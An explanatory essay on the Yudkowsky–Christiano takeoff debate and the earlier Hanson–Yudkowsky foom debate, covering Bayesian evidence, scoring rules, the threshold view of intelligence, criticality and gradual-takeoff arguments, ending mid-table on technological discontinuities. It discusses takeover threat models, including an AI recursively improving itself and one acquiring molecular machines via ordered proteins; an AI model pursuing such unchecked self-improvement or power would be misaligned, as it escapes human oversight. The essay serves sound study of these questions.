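# Falsifiable predictions as a test of rival models of intelligence, competitive advantage and scaling in debates about AI

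## The dispute and how a forecast counts as evidence

People who disagree about the risks and pace of artificial intelligence (AI) usually base their forecasts on different models, or general accounts of how intelligence, competition or computing power works. These models are hard to test because they differ most about things that have not happened yet, and afterwards almost anyone can argue that their own model fits what happened.

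Paul Christiano made roughly that complaint in September 2021, while arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky on a chat server. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to become useful by steady steps, while Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expects an abrupt and enormous jump. Yudkowsky had just written that people who accept arguments like Christiano's get "caught flatfooted" by events such as AlphaGo (the program that beat top human Go players), GPT-3 (a 2020 language model) and AlphaFold 2 (a system that predicts protein shapes). In the log of their exchange, Christiano replied that to claim such victories "you've got to be able to say something in advance about what you expect". He returned to the point several times that night. He said he could accept a disagreement with no observable consequences in the near term, but that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim credit for a worldview that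 makes great predictions.

Yudkowsky answered that his confident statements concern a late stage, after AI has begun to pull ahead of humans, and that the period before it is turbulent and hard to predict. That position is coherent, but it sits oddly with treating the events of 2016 to 2021 as a string of wins, unless he can show that his model made them more likely than Christiano's did.

### What the models disagree about

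The log is one of a series from September to November 2021 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published almost unedited. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI by the time the logs came out, began the series by arguing with Yudkowsky about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. Ngo also asked him to respond to *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by Christiano, who was at the Alignment Research Center. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Ajeya Cotra, of the funder Open Philanthropy, joined a few days later and often restated one man's position so that the other could say where he disagreed. Carl Shulman, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed trend lines and scaling with Yudkowsky.

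Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took no part, but his name keeps coming up because he and Yudkowsky had debated the question thirteen years earlier. In late 2008, they argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a single project would outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought such rapid improvement likely, while Hanson expected gradual development, with most innovations spreading among many parties. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

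The models differ on three matters, and the oldest is what intelligence is. Yudkowsky holds the threshold view, in which general intelligence has a core that brings abrupt and very large gains once a system reaches it. Hanson thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky a week after the first chat, Christiano said he did not feel that GPT-3 was missing any "core of generality" and expected its successors to improve smoothly to human level. The disagreement matters for risk because, if ability builds up piece by piece, engineers can study weakly dangerous systems before they face strongly dangerous ones. If there is a core, the last harmless system may teach them very little about the next one.

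Another question in the dispute is how long a leader keeps its lead. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor pull far ahead, such as a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, or earlier wins that make later wins easier. Information leaks and shared standards keep competitors closer together, and he thought modern economies had plenty of both. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which he said was among the things he watched most. Hanson's view had changed little by 2023, when he still judged in *What are reasonable AI fears* that one project rarely keeps a powerful technology secret for long. The danger depends almost entirely on the care and motives of a single team if the lead is long, and on what governments and competing firms do to each other if it is short.

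The third disagreement is about scaling, which means putting more computing power, data and money into methods that already work. Christiano thought that larger versions of GPT-3, with modest adjustments, would probably be enough to reach human level. Yudkowsky expected that at least one big change of architecture would have to come first. If Christiano is right, people can estimate roughly when dangerous systems will arrive from budgets and trend lines. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody can predict when someone will find the missing idea, and a great deal of hardware may already be available to multiply its effect when they do.

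The speed of AI takeoff affects what people should do now. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that a slow takeoff leaves time to test systems slightly below human level and to bring governments in, while a fast one requires the safety theory to be finished before anyone can try it out. Christiano holds the gradualist view that weaker systems will have large effects before stronger ones arrive. Others hold a slow-change view, that the limits of current methods or slow adoption will keep AI's effects modest for decades, but none of its defenders had a leading part in the 2021 conversations.

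### From a forecast to evidence

Suppose someone is choosing between two models, A and B. The odds of A against B are the probability that A is right divided by the probability that B is right. When something happens that bears on the question, Bayes' rule tells them how to change those odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the event, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event according to A divided by its probability according to B. Nothing else about the event enters the calculation, including how impressive it was or how naturally A's supporters can explain it afterwards.

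Multiplying likelihood ratios over a long series of events is awkward, so people often take the base-2 logarithm of each ratio and add the results, which are called bits of evidence. One bit doubles the odds, two bits quadruple them, and ten bits multiply them by 1,024.

This invented example is loosely based on an argument the two men had about Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant. The two models are used to forecast an AI product's yearly revenue. Under the "smooth" model, revenue will probably grow at a steady pace, while under the "jumpy" model, a leap or a stall is quite likely.

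| Revenue over the year | Smooth model | Jumpy model | Likelihood ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.5 to 3 times | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 for smooth | 1 bit |
| Grows more than 3 times | 10% | 30% | 3 to 1 for jumpy | 1.58 bits |
| Grows less than 1.5 times | 10% | 30% | 3 to 1 for jumpy | 1.58 bits |

If the two models start at even odds, a year of ordinary growth moves the odds to 2 to 1 for the smooth model, a probability of 67%. A leap would have moved them to 3 to 1 for the jumpy model. If four of five years are ordinary and one has a leap, and the chance of a leap under each model stays the same from year to year, the odds come to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 3, or about 5.3 to 1 for the smooth model. A supporter of the jumpy model will remember the leap, which was evidence for that model, but the four ordinary years outweighed it.

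Christiano made the same argument when he and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion in the autumn. He said Yudkowsky could not gain much by pointing to isolated events that Christiano had thought 10% likely. Yudkowsky would have to show that he had given those events more than 10%, without giving too little probability to the boring outcomes that make up the other 90%.

Two people who agree on how strong a piece of evidence is can still favour different models if they started with different prior odds. A reader who began at 4 to 1 for the jumpy model would still favour it by 2 to 1 after one ordinary year.

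Yudkowsky gave one of the few real likelihood ratios in the 2021 logs when he, Christiano and Cotra were discussing how much money would go into building an AI able to transform the world. He said that spending of $10 trillion would not be impossible on his model, but that Christiano's had predicted it much more strongly, "maybe something like 20x". A ratio of 20 is 4.3 bits of evidence, which would move someone who had favoured Yudkowsky's model by 9 to 1 to favouring Christiano's by about 2.2 to 1. The figure was off the cuff and Yudkowsky hedged it, but it is more useful than most of the surrounding discussion because he gave it in advance and it favoured Christiano's model over his own.

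The ratio only compares models, so a model can predict badly and still gain on its rival. Yudkowsky said that the years from 2015 to 2020 had proved him wrong because events had turned out even further from Hanson's expectations than Yudkowsky's own expectations were. If both men had written down probabilities in 2015, Yudkowsky might well have scored better than Hanson even though his own forecasts were well off. They did not, so nobody can calculate the size of any lead.

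### Why a model that permits everything gains nothing

Christiano objected most sharply to what he called the "who knows, could be anything" attitude. He had guessed that Codex's revenue would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two.

An attitude like that can gain support from events only if it comes with probabilities that differ from the rival's. Without probabilities, there is no likelihood ratio to compute, and "my model allowed for this" is true whatever happens. If the probabilities are the same as the rival's, the ratio is always 1. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky was in this second position. He suggested that Yudkowsky's model might be that all the gradual things happen and then one day the AI explodes. Such a model could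 be correct, but no event before the explosion could raise its odds against Christiano's.

The remaining possibility is that the permissive forecaster does have different probabilities and spreads them more widely. Surprises then count in his favour, as they do for the jumpy model in the table. Christiano accepted this, saying that if Yudkowsky's distribution was only a little wider than his own, a surprising result was evidence for Yudkowsky. But probabilities must add up to 100%, so any extra probability the forecaster puts on a leap must come from other outcomes, and those outcomes count against him when they happen.

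Yudkowsky did float a bet on Codex in which Christiano would take his own forecast and Yudkowsky would take "literally anything else but that". It is easy to see why Christiano wanted to bet over or under some figure instead. The first arrangement would test whether Christiano had been too precise, and it would hardly test Yudkowsky's model at all. A few days later Yudkowsky proposed a much better rule: both of them would say what they expected over the next three years, and any prediction that the other had endorsed would not count for either when it came true. In the terms used here, he was proposing to throw out the questions with a ratio of 1. (How much one should expect to learn from a question before the answer is in takes a further calculation.)

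### Scores and bets

To compare two models, we need only the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to what happened. To grade a single forecaster over many questions, we need a scoring rule, and a bad rule rewards exaggeration. The obvious rule, which awards points equal to the probability the forecaster put on what happened, has this flaw. If she believes an event is 70% likely, she maximizes her expected score by saying 100%.

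Two scoring rules avoid this. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. The table shows the scores that a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% should expect from three possible answers.

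| Stated probability | Points equal to probability (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score, base 2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.88 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.29 | −2.00 |

Under both the Brier and the logarithmic rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, whatever it is. With the Brier score, a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* = *p*.

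The rules differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score on one question is 1, but the logarithmic score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores negative infinity. This penalty agrees with Bayes' rule, under which no later evidence can restore a model that gave no chance to an event that happened. The logarithmic score uses the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, so the difference between two models' base-2 logarithmic scores is the number of bits of evidence favoring the higher-scoring model.

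Forecasts can't be scored without an agreed outcome. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to grade the 2008 debate, searched some 700 pages for predictions that evidence had since tested, and gave Hanson a slight edge. Commenters promptly disputed the grading. The post had counted the ease of sharing knowledge between neural networks as a point for Hanson, but at least two readers thought the point plainly belonged to Yudkowsky. They were now arguing about what the words of 2008 had meant rather than about the future. People operationalise a claim, restating it as a question with a date and a rule for settling it, mostly so that they can argue about its meaning beforehand.

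A bet forces people to do this, and they can lose money if they choose a number carelessly. Say one person puts an event at 10% and another at 30%. The second can buy a $20 ticket from the first that pays $100 if the event happens, and each expects to gain $10. Whenever two honest probabilities differ, some price suits both sides, so people who try for a long time and can't agree on one may not disagree about anything that can be observed soon. They may also dislike gambling or not want to take the trouble to write a contract. A bet reveals less than a stated probability, since this one shows only that the buyer's probability was above 20% and the seller's was below it.

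Yudkowsky faced another problem. While he and Christiano were trying to frame a wager on economic growth, Christiano pointed out that "you don't get to win until doom". If the main event a model predicts is the end of the world, its proponent can't collect on a bet that it will happen. The two eventually settled on a nearer-term question about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Falsifiability

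Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" passes, because one black swan would sink it. The models in this dispute seldom take that form. In November 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from remarkably little play, came close to "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of current AI. Christiano replied that he was describing what is typically true and not what is always true. If DeepMind, the laboratory that built AlphaGo, had already put a similar effort into the same problem without much success, he would have given a new project perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of big progress, and a lower chance if DeepMind had tried much harder. A result like that could count against him but could not refute him. The same goes for the largest question of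 all. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. No rival can give it more than certainty, so if it happened, the ratio against his stated forecast could not exceed 3 to 1. (It would presumably hurt the gradualist model a good deal more, since part of that one in three must be his allowance for the model being wrong.)

Popper's demand still has some use in a weaker form, which asks people to name observations that would seriously damage their view. When Yudkowsky pressed him for one, Christiano named a big AI application that comes from a clever insight in a field where few people are working. He added that one would have to quantify how big the application is and how crowded the field is. He said even a single case would seriously challenge his view if it happened close to the arrival of AI that transforms the world.

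## The view that general intelligence crosses a threshold

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share a common ancestor, but only humans went on to build nuclear power plants. He thinks this shows that a modest change to a mind can have enormous effects, and that anyone who expects AI to become powerful gradually has to explain why AI would be different.

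### From handaxes to nuclear plants

The argument appears throughout the first log between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not many of them separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimps. Those genes spread because they helped with tasks like chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people. Yet humans also mastered the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build a nuclear plant, much too quickly for evolution to have adapted their brains to each field. The abilities that helped people make handaxes must therefore have worked for many other tasks as well.

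Yudkowsky concludes that some small change to the design of a chimp-like mind opens up a very wide range of abilities at once. He argues that evolution produced this change without aiming for it, so AI researchers could too.

He uses this against a tempting way to reason about AI, which is that a system nearly as good as the one that changes the world must come first and have nearly as much effect. By his estimate, chimps have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" and not even 10% of the impact. He asks where the primate is that can drive a car with only ten times the human accident rate. (The 95% isn't a measurement of anything, but the argument only needs the shared part to be large.)

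None of this proves that AI will take the same path, and Yudkowsky did not say it would. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by many small corrections, learns shallow patterns far faster than evolution adds genes. He described GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, as less deeply general than a chimp but better at a wide variety of tasks. AI might advance a long way through such systems. He objected to Christiano's default assumption that they would transform the economy years before anyone found the deeper design.

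The argument would also fail if each improvement to a brain were much harder to find than the last, because an AI past the human level would soon stall. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues from the mathematics of evolution that improvements did not become this much harder to find as our ancestors evolved. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the species, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has a 2% chance of spreading and needs about 2,300 generations. One that raises it by 0.01% has a 0.02% chance and needs about 230,000 generations, which is comparable to the time since the split from chimps. If further improvements to the brain had soon begun to add very little fitness, evolution would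 almost have stopped producing them.

Energy use supports the same conclusion. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a better neural design could do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, evolution would have kept the saving and the brain would have shrunk. Instead it grew to about four times the size of a chimp's, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more useful. Both arguments are weaker because they measure benefit by number of offspring. As Yudkowsky admits, if people competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a small gain in intelligence could have led to a disproportionately large gain in offspring.

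### Other explanations of the human jump

Christiano replied in *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology, so their uselessness at both is little evidence of what engineers will get if they aim for useful systems from the start. Yudkowsky accepted that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" in that case, but denied that this difference justifies a return to assuming that progress will be smooth. He seems right about that, though the concession weakens his argument, because the human case shows that abrupt gains are possible but provides much less evidence about how likely they are under a different search process.

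Another reply is that much of the gap between humans and chimps comes from outside individual brains. There are far more humans, and they can talk and write, so their knowledge accumulates. The 2013 paper sets out this objection at some length. Perhaps language gave a one-time gain that an AI cannot repeat. In a population of 100 million, passing on 1% of one's knowledge instead of none might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%.

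Yudkowsky answers that humans may be barely over that threshold, since they can't copy a complete skill from one person to another as AIs might. He adds that the printing press's large effect would be odd if speech and writing had already delivered most of the benefit. He finds it very hard to believe that we have already crossed every important threshold. But he concedes that such claims are difficult to confirm or refute from records of growth, so culture could still explain a good part of the human jump.

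Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed brain size a week after the first conversation. Christiano guessed that the difference between chimps and humans was mostly brain size, or a continuation of changes already under way among primates. He had extrapolated from the effect of brain size within humans, with modest allowances for culture, and put a chimp about four standard deviations below the human average, like a person with an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky called the comparison blatantly false. He said that people who score that low have mostly suffered brain damage, rather than simply having scaled-down human brains.

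The question matters to both men because Yudkowsky agreed that the answer would change his view of AI. He said that intelligence would be less dangerous by default if brains had simply kept growing through evolution, with predictable gains in intelligence.

### Elephants, dinosaurs and birds

Yudkowsky argued that if brain size were enough, evolution should have produced general intelligence long before humans. A large animal uses a smaller share of its energy on any given amount of extra brain, so large dinosaurs should have developed it first. He also cited elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours. Christiano and Cotra answered that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons, and Christiano added that elephants need big brains mostly to control their large bodies.

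Yudkowsky thought this made the puzzle worse, because an elephant already has a large enough skull and elephant mothers do not have the difficult births that human mothers do. An elephant would only need more synapses, which would add little to its energy use. He concluded that elephants lack the "base software" to benefit much from extra synapses.

Christiano's counterexample was birds, which get a lot of intelligence out of small brains that use little energy. Such brains are evidently possible, yet primates did not evolve them, so the fact that an animal could support a trait doesn't show that evolution would have produced it. Christiano accepted that the fact that big animals aren't much smarter is modest evidence against his view. He guessed that primates beat birds to human-level intelligence "by a hair", and that elephants would have reached it in tens of millions of years, or perhaps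 100 million, and dinosaurs in hundreds of millions.

Christiano said that brain size had grown at an accelerating rate in the bird and primate lines, and both men claimed this pattern as evidence. Yudkowsky said it would be expected if better algorithms make a larger brain worth having. Christiano agreed, but said that chimps and birds must then already have had the good algorithms. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had given reasons to believe in an innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but none yet to believe in a major one between chimps and humans. Yudkowsky replied that his model did not require the later innovation in the same way. He still expected many changes to brain circuitry along the human line, but with less confidence.

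This looks like the weakest point in his case. The comparison with other animals somewhat supports the idea that algorithms matter, but it places many of the important changes well before the human line began. The threshold view requires the last step to be the dramatic one. The evidence for that is the difference between what humans and chimps have achieved, but culture can explain part of that difference, including achievements such as moon landings.

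Yudkowsky said it would help to know which gene variants affect the brain and when each arose. If many variants that rewire the brain spread while it was expanding, size alone cannot explain human intelligence. Geneticists would have to separate redesigns from adjustments that keep a larger brain working, since Christiano expects many such adjustments. A very long list of redesigns would also be a problem for the threshold view, because its argument starts from the premise that the genetic step was small.

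Cotra wanted a calculation of how quickly brains should have grown if size were the main factor. She had searched Yudkowsky's writing and found only qualitative statements. He said one could assume smooth returns on brain size and steady energy requirements, fit a curve to human ancestors, and check whether the same curve would have favored bigger brains in large dinosaurs first. He did not have such a calculation, so the argument about dinosaurs was still an intuition about its result.

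### Criticality

*Takeoff Speeds* also argues that before there are AIs that are great at improving themselves, there will be AIs that are mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The chain reaction dies out in a pile of uranium with a *k* of 0.999 but grows in one with a *k* of 1.001, even though adding a few bricks could turn the first pile into the second.

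To apply this to AI, suppose that a system makes one unit of improvement to itself, which lets it find *k* more units in the next round, and so on. After *n* rounds the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*)

| Rounds | Total improvement, *k* = 0.999 | Total improvement, *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 147,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 million |

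After 100 rounds an observer could barely tell the two systems apart. But a tiny change in a continuous input has made them different in kind, because the first will never exceed 1,000 units and the second has no limit, at least in the formula.

Whether this is also abrupt depends on how long a round takes. Ten thousand rounds take 27 years at one a day and less than three hours at one a second. Round length made a large difference in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. The level rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had been enough on their own to give the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

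The same arithmetic also gives some support to Christiano's view, because humans work on improving AI too. If they add one unit of progress every round and *k* is below 1, total progress settles at 1/(1 − *k*) units a round. That is twice the human contribution when *k* is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9 and 100 times when it is 0.99. Similarly, each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out of the pile a little, the neutron level rose and then steadied at a higher value. A system that approached the threshold gradually, with short rounds, would therefore speed up AI research a great deal before crossing it.

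The years before the threshold would look uneventful only if *k* jumped from well below 1 to above it, or if the early gains went unseen. Criticality does not imply such a jump, so the chimp-human argument has to show that a small change in design can greatly change the returns. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he meant uranium only as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that an AI that could improve itself explosively in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours. They disagreed about whether it would come more than two years earlier, in which case it would finish before the faster one arrived. As Cotra put it, both think that the time an AI would need falls at some point from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expects that number to be fairly small from the start, while Christiano expects it to start large and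 shrink.

### Self-improvement as a question of returns

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine smarter than any human could design a still smarter one, and called the result an intelligence explosion. People now usually call the process recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky treats it as a question about returns, meaning how much better an AI gets at thinking when it spends some of its thinking on improving itself. The process therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, though its name can suggest that it does.

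If returns are logarithmic, reinvestment adds almost nothing. An AI that invests a million units of work gets back 6 (in base-10 logarithms), and reinvesting those 6 raises the return to about 6.000003. Yudkowsky calls this a fizzle. In what he calls combustion, *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AIs then speed up growth gradually, and each contributes only a small part of the total. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In an explosion, *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short.

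He favours the explosion partly because an AI could use its gains to get the equivalent of a larger brain or faster neurons. Our ancestors gained a great deal from farming and science but could not use those gains to improve their brains in this way. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar point by noting that the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas engineers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. It adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and concludes that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. These are good reasons to doubt that progress stops at the human level, but they are weaker evidence about *k*, since a system could have a lot of room to improve and still improve slowly.

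The explosion also needs gains that arrive quickly. An AI would have to find them in better algorithms or rented computers, without waiting for someone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky notes that a 100-fold return in a year is far worse than a return of 0.1% an hour. The hourly return compounds to about 6,300-fold over a year. Slow experiments or clumsy machinery could hold an AI back, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile.

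In 2013 he thought an AI might get around this by predicting the structure of proteins. It could then order custom proteins from laboratories and use them to build molecular machines, which he expected to follow "very soon". As he acknowledged in 2021, AlphaFold 2 has since become good enough at predicting protein structures to start replacing other methods. It did this without being generally intelligent. The ability to predict protein structures therefore turned out to be a poor sign that the explosion was close, though AlphaFold 2 does not refute his scenario, which was about an AI already far better than humans at thinking.

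### What the view rules out and what it allows

In both of the September 2021 conversations, Christiano pressed Yudkowsky to say what his model predicted for the years before the threshold. In the second, Cotra asked him what the model ruled out. The table lists what Yudkowsky said about the main cases.

| Event before the threshold | Yudkowsky's position in 2021 |
|---|---|
| World output doubles within four years | Ruled out |
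| AI revenue and AI investment both reach trillions of dollars | "Pretty darn prohibited" |
| A company gears up to build a factory that copies itself, including its mining and chips | Would show that Christiano's model was right |
| An AI passes a full Turing test, with skilled judges trying to catch it out | Not expected |
| The most direct possible scaling of GPT-3 produces deep general intelligence | Not expected |
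| AI raises world economic growth to 10% a year | Allowed, but much more like Christiano's model |
| A single project to build general AI costs more than $50 billion | Allowed, and weak evidence for Christiano |
| Ten years pass in which AI becomes important but not generally intelligent | Allowed, and mildly surprising |
| Self-driving cars spread and coding assistants become far better | Allowed |
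| The decisive system has no very profitable predecessor | Allowed, and likely if it arrives soon |

Some of the firmest predictions have little to do with intelligence. Yudkowsky expected rules and bureaucracy to keep half-finished AI out of the economy, just as a company can design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it. He told Christiano and colleagues that world output might well double before general AI in a world with open borders and without today's limits on housing and medicine. So if AI did transform the economy early, he could say he had been wrong about regulators and still believe in the threshold. The prediction about scaling GPT-3 tests the threshold more directly, but he worried that an unforeseen trick might make the next system work.

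His model does not predict a date or which field will break its trend next. He said that in 2015 he couldn't have picked out Go as the next one. In the 2013 paper, the time from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence could be anything from seconds to years. He did make one weak general prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a task to passing the best humans will keep getting shorter.

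Christiano suggested some signs that would favour Yudkowsky's model, including AI that looks very smart but adds little value, an AI industry that stays small, and sharp breaks in the relation between a system's size and its performance. The first two would be hard to tell apart from ordinary disappointment with AI, and he admitted that making the signs precise would take a lot of work.

The numerical example shows why Yudkowsky is more confident about what happens after the threshold. Below the threshold, progress is the human contribution multiplied by some factor, so forecasting it requires knowing what companies will spend, what regulators will allow and which team will try which idea. Above the threshold, the human contribution soon stops mattering. With *k* at 1.001, a system that starts with a tenth of the effort still reaches any high level, about 2,300 rounds later. A forecaster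 who was sure that *k* would go well above 1 could reasonably be sure of the outcome with very little idea of what the decade before it would look like.

That explains the confidence, but the argument then depends on the value of *k*, and the events that would show it most clearly come late. Yudkowsky thought that only his model predicted some observations, and regretted that they came so near the end. He told Christiano that in some sad scenarios there would be "some tiny utility" in having Christiano declare him right six months before the end.

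## The view that progress is gradual and competition keeps leads small

Christiano also expects AI to eventually improve itself extremely fast, but only after weaker systems have obviously and dramatically changed the world. He calls this a slow takeoff. The name is a little misleading, because AI's large effects begin longer before superintelligence in his model than in Yudkowsky's.

Hanson held an earlier version of this view. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of his side of the 2008 debate, AI would arrive as industry did. Various people worked out gears, then steam engines, then railways, each building on earlier inventions, and the world changed over decades with no single moment when industrialisation happened. Hanson also thought that innovations spread, so no project could keep enough of them to itself to leave everyone else behind. He expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of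 human brains running on computers. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on that prediction, which looks less likely now that machine learning has moved so much faster than brain copying.

### A slightly worse system, slightly earlier

*Takeoff Speeds* argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If so, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world their predecessors have already transformed.

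The argument also depends on somebody paying for the weaker system. Suppose a group can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, because its owners would then have had six months of enormous profits. Similarly, a rival seeking military power could have spent less, gained a smaller but still large advantage, and used it before the leader was ready. The model therefore predicts small leads as well as gradual progress, because a group could get far ahead only if everyone else had ignored a very profitable opportunity for a long time.

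Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. He guesses that, at the current rate of progress, the time a system would need to improve itself explosively might halve each year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so a system that needs two hours would come about 13 years after one that needs two years. The slower system would have finished long before then.

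Yudkowsky rejects the second premise. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also knows of no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. These examples show that similar technology need not have similar effects. But Bitcoin was worth almost nothing in its first year, so it also fits Christiano's picture of a weak first version that grows.

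Yudkowsky's objection about money is harder to answer. Investors will pay for each weaker system on time only if they know which line of research is profitable, and Yudkowsky thinks important advances often come from places few people were watching. He compared AI with financial markets, which he thought had reacted late to Covid and to the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company. If traders who can buy or sell a share in seconds still react late, it is odd to assume that investors in AI, who face much higher barriers, will fund every useful step as soon as it would be profitable. Christiano only needs investors to be roughly right, perhaps to within a few years, but he expects the takeoff itself to last about that long.

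### Innovation and industry

Christiano accepted that the two models differ over whether powerful AI will look like an "innovation" or an "industry". An innovation starts with a few people trying something new. The first version may beat everything before it on some measure, but it is usually too poor to matter much. Once its value becomes clear, investors fund it and thousands of people look for improvements. They soon use up the easy ones, and progress becomes the sum of many small steps, which is much easier to predict than any one of them.

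Big jumps can still happen under this model. Christiano expected them often in individual projects that had been doing something badly and in fields that few people work on, but not at the frontier of a crowded field. By 2021 he considered deep learning, the method used to train large neural networks such as GPT-3, a typical industry, with fewer surprises as it grew.

Yudkowsky replied that a big field can have neglected areas. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with comparable backing was trying to build a similar system. He thinks the decisive AI could likewise be a strange prototype at the edge of an enormous industry.

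Shulman also argued that if AI helps to build better AI and better chips, and investors invest heavily, progress will accelerate wildly even without a sudden algorithmic leap. A leap at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle", and such leaps have been very rare in computer science. Their rarity counts against the threshold view, but the coincidence of timing may not, because in Yudkowsky's model the leap starts the explosion.

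The two sides disagree about what the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, the 1903 Flyer, shows about progress. In Yudkowsky's view, earlier machines didn't fly and then one did, and he doubts that anyone could have predicted the date by studying the travel industry. Cotra, putting Christiano's case, said that the Flyer corresponds to AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew researchers back to the method. On this reading, the present corresponds to the later decades in which aircraft slowly became useful. She said Christiano's model predicts smooth progress in things that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in things like height flown, which almost nobody was working on.

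Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that the quality of a first version depends on the technology. The weakness of the first aeroplane is little evidence of how capable the first generally intelligent AI would be. The comparison with AlexNet supports Christiano's view only if today's methods lead all the way to such an AI, which is one of the things he and Yudkowsky disagree about.

### Jumps in past technologies

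Researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop, looked for sudden jumps in 38 past trends. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

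AI Impacts found ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump, but AI Impacts had chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. On average, only 1.4% of new data points in a trend were such jumps. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposed, for comparison, that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8%.

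The kind of measure matters a lot. The table counts every jump AI Impacts found, including those where the earlier trend was unclear.

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A physical quantity, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
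| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

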